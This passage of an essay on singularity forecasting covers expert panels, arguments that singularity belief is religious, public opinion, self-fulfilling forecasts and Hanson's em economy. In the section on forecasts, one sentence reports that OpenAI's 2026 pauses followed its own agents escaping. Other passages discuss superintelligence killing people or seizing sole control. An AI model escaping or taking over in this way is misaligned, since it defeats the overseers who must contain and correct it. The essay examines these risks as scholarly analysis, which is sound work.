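The institute now runs a panel called LEAP, which it questions repeatedly over three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. The prize rules require a two-year wait after publication,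 so official confirmation is some way off. If the claim is correct, the median expert was right to think this more likely than not but allowed far too much time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that its panel still expects AGI to take decades. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement by 2050. Together these forecasts imply a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

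The missed forecasts are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel does, but they don't show how much earlier, because they mostly concern test scores, which can rise long before hospitals or factories change. They also don't show whom to believe about the dangers, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk.

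Panels can also go wrong in how they word a question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would later choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, but *Introducing LEAP* reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer "20 per cent" for rapid progress despite thinking it has no chance. The institute corrected the error after readers found it.

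METR (2025) worked with the institute to try a more useful kind of question. In a pilot survey, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how this would affect society, under several hypothetical conditions. The sample is too small to represent either group, but questions like these let forecasters who disagree about AGI say in advance what would change their minds.

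### Is it a religion?

Some critics think people believe in a singularity much as others believe in heaven, and doubt that these believers care much about forecasting records. *Singularity Hypotheses* includes two chapters that make this argument, with replies to both.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes about people who expect to live for ever as software, such as Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Her argument goes roughly like this:

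1. Their belief has the structure of a religion. A program replaces the soul, a simulation replaces the resurrection, and vast artificial minds replace God. Like the medieval rabbi Maimonides, they promise a bliss that nobody alive can understand.
2. The belief requires that a simulated person really is the person who died. Its supporters say that a person is a pattern of information, so anything with the same pattern is the same person.
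3. This leads to a contradiction. If engineers make two copies of a dead woman's pattern, each copy is her. The copies must then be the same person as each other, even if one lives on Earth and the other near a distant star.
4. Supporters hold on to the theory regardless. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he was still alive would not be him, but he says that his personal philosophy remains the same.

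Proudfoot concludes that the belief rests on faith as much as on science. She explains its appeal through terror management theory, according to which people believe in some kind of immortality to protect themselves from the terror of knowing they will die.

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, agrees about the resemblance to religion and finds the psychological explanation plausible, but he calls the argument about copies "analytic nitpicking". He writes that nearly all his atoms and opinions have changed since he was a child, and that he is the same person only because the change was continuous. He therefore rejects the idea that loading someone's file decades after death would bring that person back, but accepts that replacing a living body with electronics piece by piece might keep someone alive indefinitely.

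This dispute matters a great deal to the posthuman scenario but hardly at all to the machine scenario, because an intelligence explosion could happen whether or not a copy of Kurzweil would be the same person as him.

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello attack the machine scenario itself and accuse its believers of fideism, or belief with little or no evidence. They criticize Chalmers's three-premise argument that there will be machines far more intelligent than humans. The argument is valid, so they would accept it as a rational basis for belief if each premise were at least probable.

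They thought the premises were inadequate. In 2012, after decades of research, no machine could hold a conversation as well as a toddler or reliably write programs set as exercises for beginners. They also complained that nobody had explained what intelligence above the human level would consist of, apart from speed. They added that a singularity might happen anyway.

Vinge replied that pure logic is of little use outside mathematics. He argued that people who plan for an uncertain future compare scenarios and watch for signs of each, and that a little unjustified faith among entrepreneurs produces inventions as well as failures. By his definition, a machine that could pass for human in conversation and ran much faster than a person would already be superhuman in a weak sense. He thought computers of the time could probably write simple programs.

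Elsewhere in the chapter, Bringsjord and his co-authors argued that human-level AI isn't certain, because human minds might do things no ordinary computer can. Michael Anissimov, an advocate of planning for superintelligence, objected that cognitive science gives little reason to think so and that earlier claims about human uniqueness have a poor record. His reply makes the idea look unlikely, but their argument requires only that it be possible.

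Their practical evidence is now out of date. Chatbots converse fluently, and Anthropic says AI writes most of the company's code. By their own standard, believing the first premise, that people will build human-level AI, no longer requires faith. The other two premises depend on the returns to research, which nobody has measured well. Their standard is also too lenient, because each premise can be probable when the conclusion isn't, as with the Argument from Acceleration.

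Like Clarke's psychoanalytic account, terror management theory could explain the belief without refuting it, as Proudfoot acknowledges in a footnote. But a believer's motives do affect how much weight to give their word. If Kurzweil would predict a singularity whether or not one was coming, his prediction is not evidence for it. If a chip engineer is three times as likely to predict a singularity when one is coming as when one isn't, a listener who thought it 50 per cent likely should raise that to 75 per cent on hearing the engineer's prediction. Sceptics' views should be discounted in the same way, since a lawyer, for example, has a motive to doubt that AI could make legal training worthless.

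Terror management theory has also lost support since Proudfoot used it. The theory predicts that people will defend their culture's values more strongly after thinking about their own death, so in its standard experiment some participants write about dying. Twenty-one laboratories later repeated one such experiment with more than 2,000 people and did not find the predicted effect.

### What other people think

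Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist in Helsinki, has studied attitudes to mind uploading, the technology that Proudfoot's believers hope for. In 2018 he and his colleagues published four studies with 952 participants, who read a story about a scientist transferring his mind out of his brain and judged whether this was wrong. People condemned it more if they were easily disgusted by sexual matters or valued purity, and less if they knew a lot of science fiction.

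The group's later work bears more directly on religion. People who feared death tended to approve of uploading, and in a study of 1,007 people, those who believed in an afterlife tended to disapprove. This would make sense if uploading and belief in heaven were competing ways to relieve the same fear, so Proudfoot may be right about the motive even though the standard experiment failed. But the studies measured approval, and a person can approve of uploading without expecting it to work. They also can't show that fear causes the approval.

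Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied attitudes to human extinction, the worst outcome of the machine scenario. Their 2019 paper reports experiments with about 2,500 people in the United States and Britain. In the main experiment, participants ranked three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

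The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the last step is by far the worst, because it also prevents all future generations. Most people disagreed, but their answers depended heavily on the version of the question:

| Version | Share who thought the last step was worse |
|---|---|
| People die | 23% |
| Zebras die | 44% |
| People can no longer have children, but nobody dies | 47% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
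| People die, but survivors would go on to a very long and much better future | 77% |

Participants seem to have thought mainly about the victims. Many more of them considered what extinction would prevent when the question involved no human deaths or drew attention to the future. The catastrophe was equally likely in every version. A government that asks voters how much they would pay to avoid extinction could therefore get very different answers depending on how it describes what would be lost.

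Surveys about superintelligence need similar caution. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban on AI that surpasses humans, asked 2,000 American adults about such AI. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent wanted development as fast as possible. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign, asked a milder question that summer about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

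AI experts are much more optimistic. In another Pew report from 2025, 56 per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts may be biased, since many of them earn their living from AI and few work in the occupations it threatens.

A single survey can't show whether people change their minds as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute began to track this in 2026 by repeating a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which it had first asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public in the summer of 2025. More people could also begin to act on opinions they already hold, as the voters who cited AI in November's exit poll may have done.

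### Forecasts that change what happens

*Singularity Hypotheses* asks about reflexive forecasts, which can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. By Merton's definition, the prediction must be false at first and come true only because people act on it.

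Predictions of AGI could be self-fulfilling because they affect investment. Suppose the chance of AGI within ten years is 10 per cent if investors spend little and 40 per cent if they spend heavily, and they spend heavily only if forecasters put the chance at 25 per cent or more. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 40 per cent would then both be correct, because the first would lead investors to spend little and the second would lead them to spend heavily. Even a perfect record would not show whether a forecaster had discovered something about technology or had only persuaded investors.

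Chip makers turned a forecast, Moore's law, into a schedule. From the 1990s they published joint plans that took continued progress at that pace as a target, and each company invested on the assumption that its suppliers and rivals would keep up. They could meet the schedule only as long as it was physically possible.

Warnings can do the opposite by prompting precautions. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 40 per cent if nobody expected one, and that each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that remove half a point of risk. A forecaster who announces 40 per cent brings the risk down to 20 per cent and looks alarmist. The only forecast that stays right after publication is about 27 per cent. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that such a forecast exists as long as people's reactions don't jump as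 the forecast changes.

One person's predictions can have both effects. Yudkowsky spent years warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is not a neutral judge, but if he is even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings sped up the development of the technology he was warning about.

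To tell a self-fulfilling forecast from one that was simply correct, researchers need to know whether investors were responding to the forecast or to the technology. Investors' internal memos, which often give the reasons for a decision, would help. A prominent forecast that contained little new technical information would be a natural experiment. *AI 2027* might have been one, but it came out on 3 April 2025, the day after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so share prices from that week can't isolate its effect.

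It is even harder to tell a successful warning from a false alarm, because in both cases the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers would misread the new date, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong, even in countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had done much less to prepare. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, although those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired.

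The same comparison could work for AI if some laboratories took a warning seriously and others ignored it. Researchers would need to include near misses, because disasters may be too rare to compare on their own. They would also have to separate responses to warnings from responses to accidents. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after its own agents had escaped, so they were responses to accidents. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run is a better candidate for a response to a warning, since Amodei said that no accident had prompted it.

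To measure directly how people react to AGI forecasts, researchers could give fund managers and safety officials the same technical evidence about AI, show some a forecast of AGI in 2030 and others a forecast of 2050, and ask each person to divide a budget. If the earlier date moves a lot of money into data centres and little into safety, publishing that forecast is likely to help it come true.

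## Whether theories about people apply to posthuman societies

The theories covered so far describe human investors, voters and researchers. A singularity would bring minds that are not human, or are no longer human, and Vinge thinks nothing we know now will describe what they do. He calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He says science fiction writers noticed the problem first, because their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

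Kurzweil also compares the singularity to a black hole, but he takes the comparison less literally than Vinge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he points out that physicists do reason about the insides of black holes, and he describes life after the singularity in some detail.

As an argument against applying social theories, the objection goes like this:

1. Researchers have tested social theories only on humans.
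2. Posthumans and superintelligences will differ profoundly from humans.
3. A theory tested on one kind of mind says nothing about a profoundly different kind.
4. Social theories therefore say nothing about a society of posthumans or superintelligences.

Even if Vinge's objection is right, it rules out only forecasts of wages, ownership or government once superintelligences are in charge. It doesn't apply to his claim that competition will lead somebody to build a superintelligence, or to theories about races to build one, investment and regulation, because these are about human governments and companies.

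Vinge himself makes some forecasts of that kind. He expects a posthuman world to have plenty of uses for automation of roughly human ability, such as self-aware programs that run the lower functions of larger minds. This is a claim about the division of labour, which economists have studied since Adam Smith.

### Rats, random traders and butterflies

The first premise is false. In the 1970s the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio gave rats a budget of lever presses to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix. When one drink became more expensive, the rats bought less of it. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with computer programs that made random bids but could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as it does with human traders.

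Economists also study organisations whose members together know more than any one person does. In a selection of emails by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan remarks that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. An economist can still predict that Boeing will charge more if its only rival closes.

How much the new minds differ from ours depends on where they come from. Vinge distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is better in kind. He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of very fast thinking. A brain emulation would at first be superhuman only in the weak sense, so the second premise is doubtful for emulations and much more plausible for a superintelligence designed from scratch.

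Vinge's claim became weaker when other people examined it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it in 1998 (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied before an open email discussion. Vinge now said that progress after a singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge had not literally meant "unknowable", but later complained that the claim seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The weaker version is more believable, but it doesn't support the conclusion that social theories don't apply to posthuman societies.

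In the same discussion, Hal Finney considered the common comparison between humans facing posthumans and insects facing humans. He pointed out that butterflies do predict us in a limited way. They avoid large animals, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do very well from living with us. We might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

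Finney's comparison is less comforting than it sounds. Butterflies avoid large animals because those that didn't were more likely to die, and humans may not get many attempts at dealing with superintelligences. A butterfly's instincts also don't help it foresee that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow. Similarly, we could predict what posthumans will do in small matters but fail to predict the actions that determine whether we survive.

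### Scarcity, motives and institutions

The third premise fails because theories differ in what they assume, and some results need only scarcity or competition. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that people tend to buy less of something when its price rises even if they choose at random. Suppose each shopper has $10 and spends a random share of it on bread. The average shopper spends $5, which buys five loaves at $1 each or two and a half at $2. The result requires a limited budget but no particular desires, so it should hold for a posthuman as long as something the posthuman wants is scarce.

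Other results depend on human motives. In his 1998 paper on explosive growth, summarised in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, Hanson says that human impatience limits rates of return in an economy that grows slowly. If people want 4 per cent a year for waiting, they won't fund a project that returns 2 per cent. A society of more patient minds would fund it and might grow faster. Thinking speed also matters, because an emulation that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person would experience a thousand years of waiting for each year's 5 per cent return.

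A third type of result depends on human institutions. Political scientists expect two parties to compete for voters in the middle, because those voters decide elections. This assumes that nobody can create voters. If someone in a town of 1,000 people could copy herself 1,000 times before an election, and each copy could vote, she would win without persuading anyone.

Competition may disappear as well. If a single superintelligence controlled everything, it would still have limited energy, but it would have no rivals or customers, and most of economics would barely apply to it.

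### Popper and Lucas

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because knowledge strongly influences history and we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this with the wheel. Anyone who predicted its invention in enough detail to say what a wheel was would already have invented it.

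This is a serious problem for anyone who describes what superintelligences will do, since most of what superintelligences do will depend on discoveries that no human has made. It is equally serious for claims that history is heading for a singularity. But Popper exempted predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. For example, an economist can predict that wages will fall if workers become cheap to copy, without predicting whether or when anyone will learn to copy them.

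The economist Robert Lucas raised a different difficulty in 1976. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When governments accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms came to expect rising prices and allowed for them in wages and contracts, and the relationship broke down. Lucas concluded that economists can't rely on a measured regularity after conditions change, because people change their behaviour in response.

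Many of the numbers in the debate about a singularity are regularities of this sort. For example, economists measured how easily machines replace workers in economies where a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. Lucas wanted economists to build models from people's tastes and the available technology, which a change of policy doesn't affect. A singularity would change both, so the models would have to rest on something more basic, such as limited energy or the time a signal takes to travel. His critique therefore weakens existing measurements more than it weakens arguments like Becker's.

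### Hanson's society of emulations

Hanson has gone further than anyone else in ignoring the objection. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, assumes that engineers learn to copy a brain into a computer before they learn to write software as intelligent as a person. He compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which an engineer can do without understanding how the program works. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the resulting society, down to its offices and its love affairs. ("Em" is his word for a brain emulation.)

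His forecasts depend on theories of several kinds:

| Subject | What Hanson expects | Main theory | What it needs besides scarcity and competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | They fall nearly to the cost of running a copy | Supply and demand | Freedom to make copies |
| Population | Copies of a few people become the majority | Natural selection | Copies that keep the original's values |
| Cities | Most ems live in a few dense cities | Urban economics | Work that requires quick conversation |
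| Families | Copies of one person share reputations and debts | Theories of reputation and insurance | Copies that care what happens to one another |
| Politics | Taxing ems works better than banning them | Welfare economics | Governments that pay the losers |

**Wages.** Suppose an em's hardware rents for $5 an hour, including power, and its work earns $50. Anyone who pays for another copy gains $45 an hour, so people make more copies. As the number of workers grows, employers pay each one less, and copying stops being profitable only when the wage is close to $5. How many copies this takes depends on how quickly the wage falls:

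| Fall in the wage when the number of workers doubles | Workers when the wage reaches $5 | Total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 29% | 100 times as many | 10 times as high |
| 21% | 1,000 times as many | 100 times as high |

Each worker earns a tenth as much in every case, but total wages can still rise enormously. At $5 an hour, the entire wage pays for hardware, so a human who needs $10 an hour to live can't compete. Similarly, in the models of full automation, human wages settle at the cost of the machines.

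The ems don't all have to accept this. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If most ems insisted on $20 an hour but a few good lawyers would work for $6, copies of those few would take over the profession.

The result depends on competition. If one company owned the only suitable lawyer, and the wage fell by 29 per cent with each doubling of the number of lawyers, the company would earn the most by charging $10 an hour and making only 25 times as many lawyers. Hanson expects something like this where training is expensive, since the owners of a well-trained em would want to recover their costs, as software companies do.

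If one em in a population of 1,000 doubles the number of its copies every month and the other 999 never copy themselves, there will be 1,024 of these copies after ten months, slightly more than half of the population. After twenty months they will make up 99.9 per cent. Biologists would expect the same of bacteria. Selection among people is much slower, because a generation takes decades and children often reject their parents' values.

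Hanson expects selection to favour the ems who earn the highest long-term return on their copies, their skills and even their leisure, not the ones most eager to copy themselves. Ems who copy themselves merely because they like company will eventually run out of money. He also expects ems to care less about death. An em that ends after a day's work, while another copy lives on, might think of this as we think of forgetting a party after drinking too much.

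**Cities.** Urban economists explain cities by the advantages of being close to other people, which crowding eventually offsets. The typical em in *The Age of Em* thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. A signal takes about 56 milliseconds to go from London to New York and back by optical fibre, which would feel like almost a minute to such an em. For the delay to feel like only a tenth of a second, its colleagues would have to be within about 10 kilometres. This reasoning depends on the speed of light and hardly at all on human nature, apart from the assumption that ems work by talking.

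The need for cooling would limit how tightly ems could be packed. In 1994 Hanson calculated that an em 7 millimetres tall, with a brain 260 times as fast as a human one, would use about 16 watts. He thought billions of them could live in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. Each billion would need 16 gigawatts, about as much as sixteen large nuclear reactors produce.

**Families.** Copies of one person would have the same character at first, so a lender could learn about one from the behaviour of another. Hanson suggests that lenders might refuse a loan to any em whose copy had deliberately defaulted. Courts could hold all the copies responsible for a crime by one, and the copies could insure themselves against the fines. There is a partial precedent among Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. According to the economic historian Avner Greif, a group of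 them kept their agents honest by agreeing that none of them would employ an agent who had cheated any member.

Hanson's psychological claims are less well supported. He expects an em with a million copies to try hard to be different from them, because he says identical twins who live together differ much more than twins who grow up apart. But in 1990 Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported that twins raised apart were about as similar in personality, interests and attitudes as twins raised together. Even accurate findings about twins might not apply to an em with a million copies.

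Hanson expects a strong reaction against "machine-people" who work for very little. He thinks a ban would fail unless every country joined it, and that delay would make things worse. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the arrival of ems would be more sudden and the first few would have a greater advantage. He would rather tax ems and give the money to those who lose from the change. Since total wealth would rise, everyone could in theory be better off.

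Economists have often recommended free trade on the same grounds, and governments have seldom fully compensated the losers. Hanson admits that political systems often fail to find deals of this kind. He also notes that, if each copy counts as a person, his tax takes from the poor to give to the relatively rich. A democracy in which ems could vote might soon repeal the tax.

### Property, editing and a long chain of guesses

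The economist Bryan Caplan was disappointed with *The Age of Em*. In a critique for Econlib (2016), he wrote that even if he granted Hanson's premise about the technology, the reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". Caplan is a friendly reader of Hanson. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as saying that he usually reacts to Hanson's research by thinking "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

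The most important assumption is probably that property stays secure. Humans can't earn a living by working in Hanson's world, so they depend on rents, shares and interest. He argues that groups who could seize other people's property seldom do. Short people, for example, don't kill tall people, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they might be the next victims. Ems would also need courts and contracts to deal with each other, and robbing humans would reduce trust in both.

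The comparison between short and tall people leaves out speed. Hanson says that violence is more common between groups that live apart, which is why he wants ems to live and work among humans. But a sentence that takes a human ten seconds to say would seem to last nearly three hours to an em that thinks a thousand times as fast, so friendships would be difficult. Humans' property might also be insecure, because two years of human time would feel like two thousand to these ems, and hardly anyone today holds property by a title that old.

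Another criticism is that minds like ours might not last long in such an economy. If an employer can delete an em's boredom or its wish for a family, theories that depend on human motives stop applying. Hanson replies that brains are too complicated to redesign soon, and that even evolution mostly added new parts and left the old ones alone. He accepts that his forecasts would no longer hold once engineers could change minds substantially or build equally good AI at a competitive cost. In *The Age of Em* he thinks this might take only a year or two of human time, which would be a very long time for fast ems.

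Human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before brain emulation. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson says he asked AI researchers with at least twenty years in their field how far it had come towards human abilities in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. That estimate looks far too slow in 2026. Brain emulation has advanced much less. In 2024, neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has roughly 86 billion.

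This undermines Hanson's description of a future society more than his method. His result about wages doesn't depend on what workers want, so it applies to any worker that is cheap to copy, including an AI. But his forecasts about families and love affairs depend on the workers having human minds.

As with the Argument from Acceleration, a long argument can fail even if each step is probable. Six steps that are each 90 per cent likely given the ones before have only a 53 per cent chance of all being right, and *The Age of Em* makes hundreds of claims. Hanson answers that he applied standard results at each step, and that specialists can correct a detailed picture more easily than a vague one. He also claimed only modest accuracy, expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions held, and in at least 10 per cent overall. His claims also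 don't form a single chain, so a mistake about cities would leave his conclusion about wages intact.

### Are they just our children?

In a comment in *Singularity Hypotheses*, Hanson argues that people who fear AI are describing an old problem between generations. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned in their chapter that machines far more capable than us might destroy what we value. Hanson quotes the warning with "machines" and "AI" changed to "descendants", and it still makes sense. He says that as humanity's power has grown faster, its values have also changed faster, so each generation lives to see younger and more powerful people whose values it dislikes. In his view, it hardly matters whether our successors are machines.

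Some evidence from humans supports this. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart found larger differences in values between old and young people in countries whose economies had grown quickly.

Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted to slow AI development until researchers could give AI stable and desirable goals. Hanson calls this "value totalitarianism", because either every team must agree on the values or the first successful team must stop all the others. He compares it to brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can never question what they learned. He still thinks the proposal should be among the options.

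Yudkowsky and others who think AI values differ in kind from human ones have a good answer to the comparison between AIs and children. A daughter may reject her parents' religion, but her brain develops from the same sort of genes as theirs, so she will probably also feel affection, boredom and pain. An AI will have motives like these only if its training happens to produce them. Parents also expect to die of old age, whereas these writers fear that an AI could kill people to use the atoms in their bodies for something else.

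Hanson's comparison therefore works much better for ems than for an AI designed from scratch. Current language models are somewhere in between. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which may give them some human values. But developers then train them to score well on tasks, and nobody knows how much of those values survives. Hanson's warning about power doesn't depend on the comparison, because a project that could stop everyone else from building AI would be dangerous even if its members' fears about AI were correct.

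### Minds unlike ours

In another chapter of the same book, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argue that human minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds. A superintelligence need not have human emotions or goals, or a brain organised like ours, though people tend to imagine it as a very clever person. Fox and Yampolskiy want a science of mind that doesn't take humans as its model.

Their argument is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on a superintelligence being proud, greedy or grateful. It is less useful for predicting which minds will exist, because companies build systems that customers will pay for and that can work with people, rather than choosing at random from all possible designs. That rules out most of the possibilities. The restriction may not last, since other AIs could build later systems.

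Some theories might fit machines better than they fit people. Economists often assume that people pursue consistent goals and make no mistakes, but psychologists have spent decades showing otherwise. A machine designed to pursue a goal efficiently could behave much more as economists assume. If intelligence is how well a mind achieves its goals, as Fox and Yampolskiy define it, the most intelligent machines are more likely to behave this way.

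Social scientists can now test their theories on AI systems. In 2023 the economist John Horton gave language models some well-known questions from behavioural economics, such as whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, and found that they often answered as people do. But the models were trained on human writing, which includes reports of those experiments, so they may only have been reproducing human answers.

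A better experiment would compare several kinds of mind in a market with human traders, language models, and simpler programs that have learned to trade only from profit and loss. Researchers could change the rules, for instance by letting successful traders pay to copy themselves, and see which predictions hold for all three groups. If copying lowered earnings in every group but only the humans and language models shared their profits fairly, that would support applying theories of competition to posthumans and count against assuming that posthumans will have a sense of fairness.
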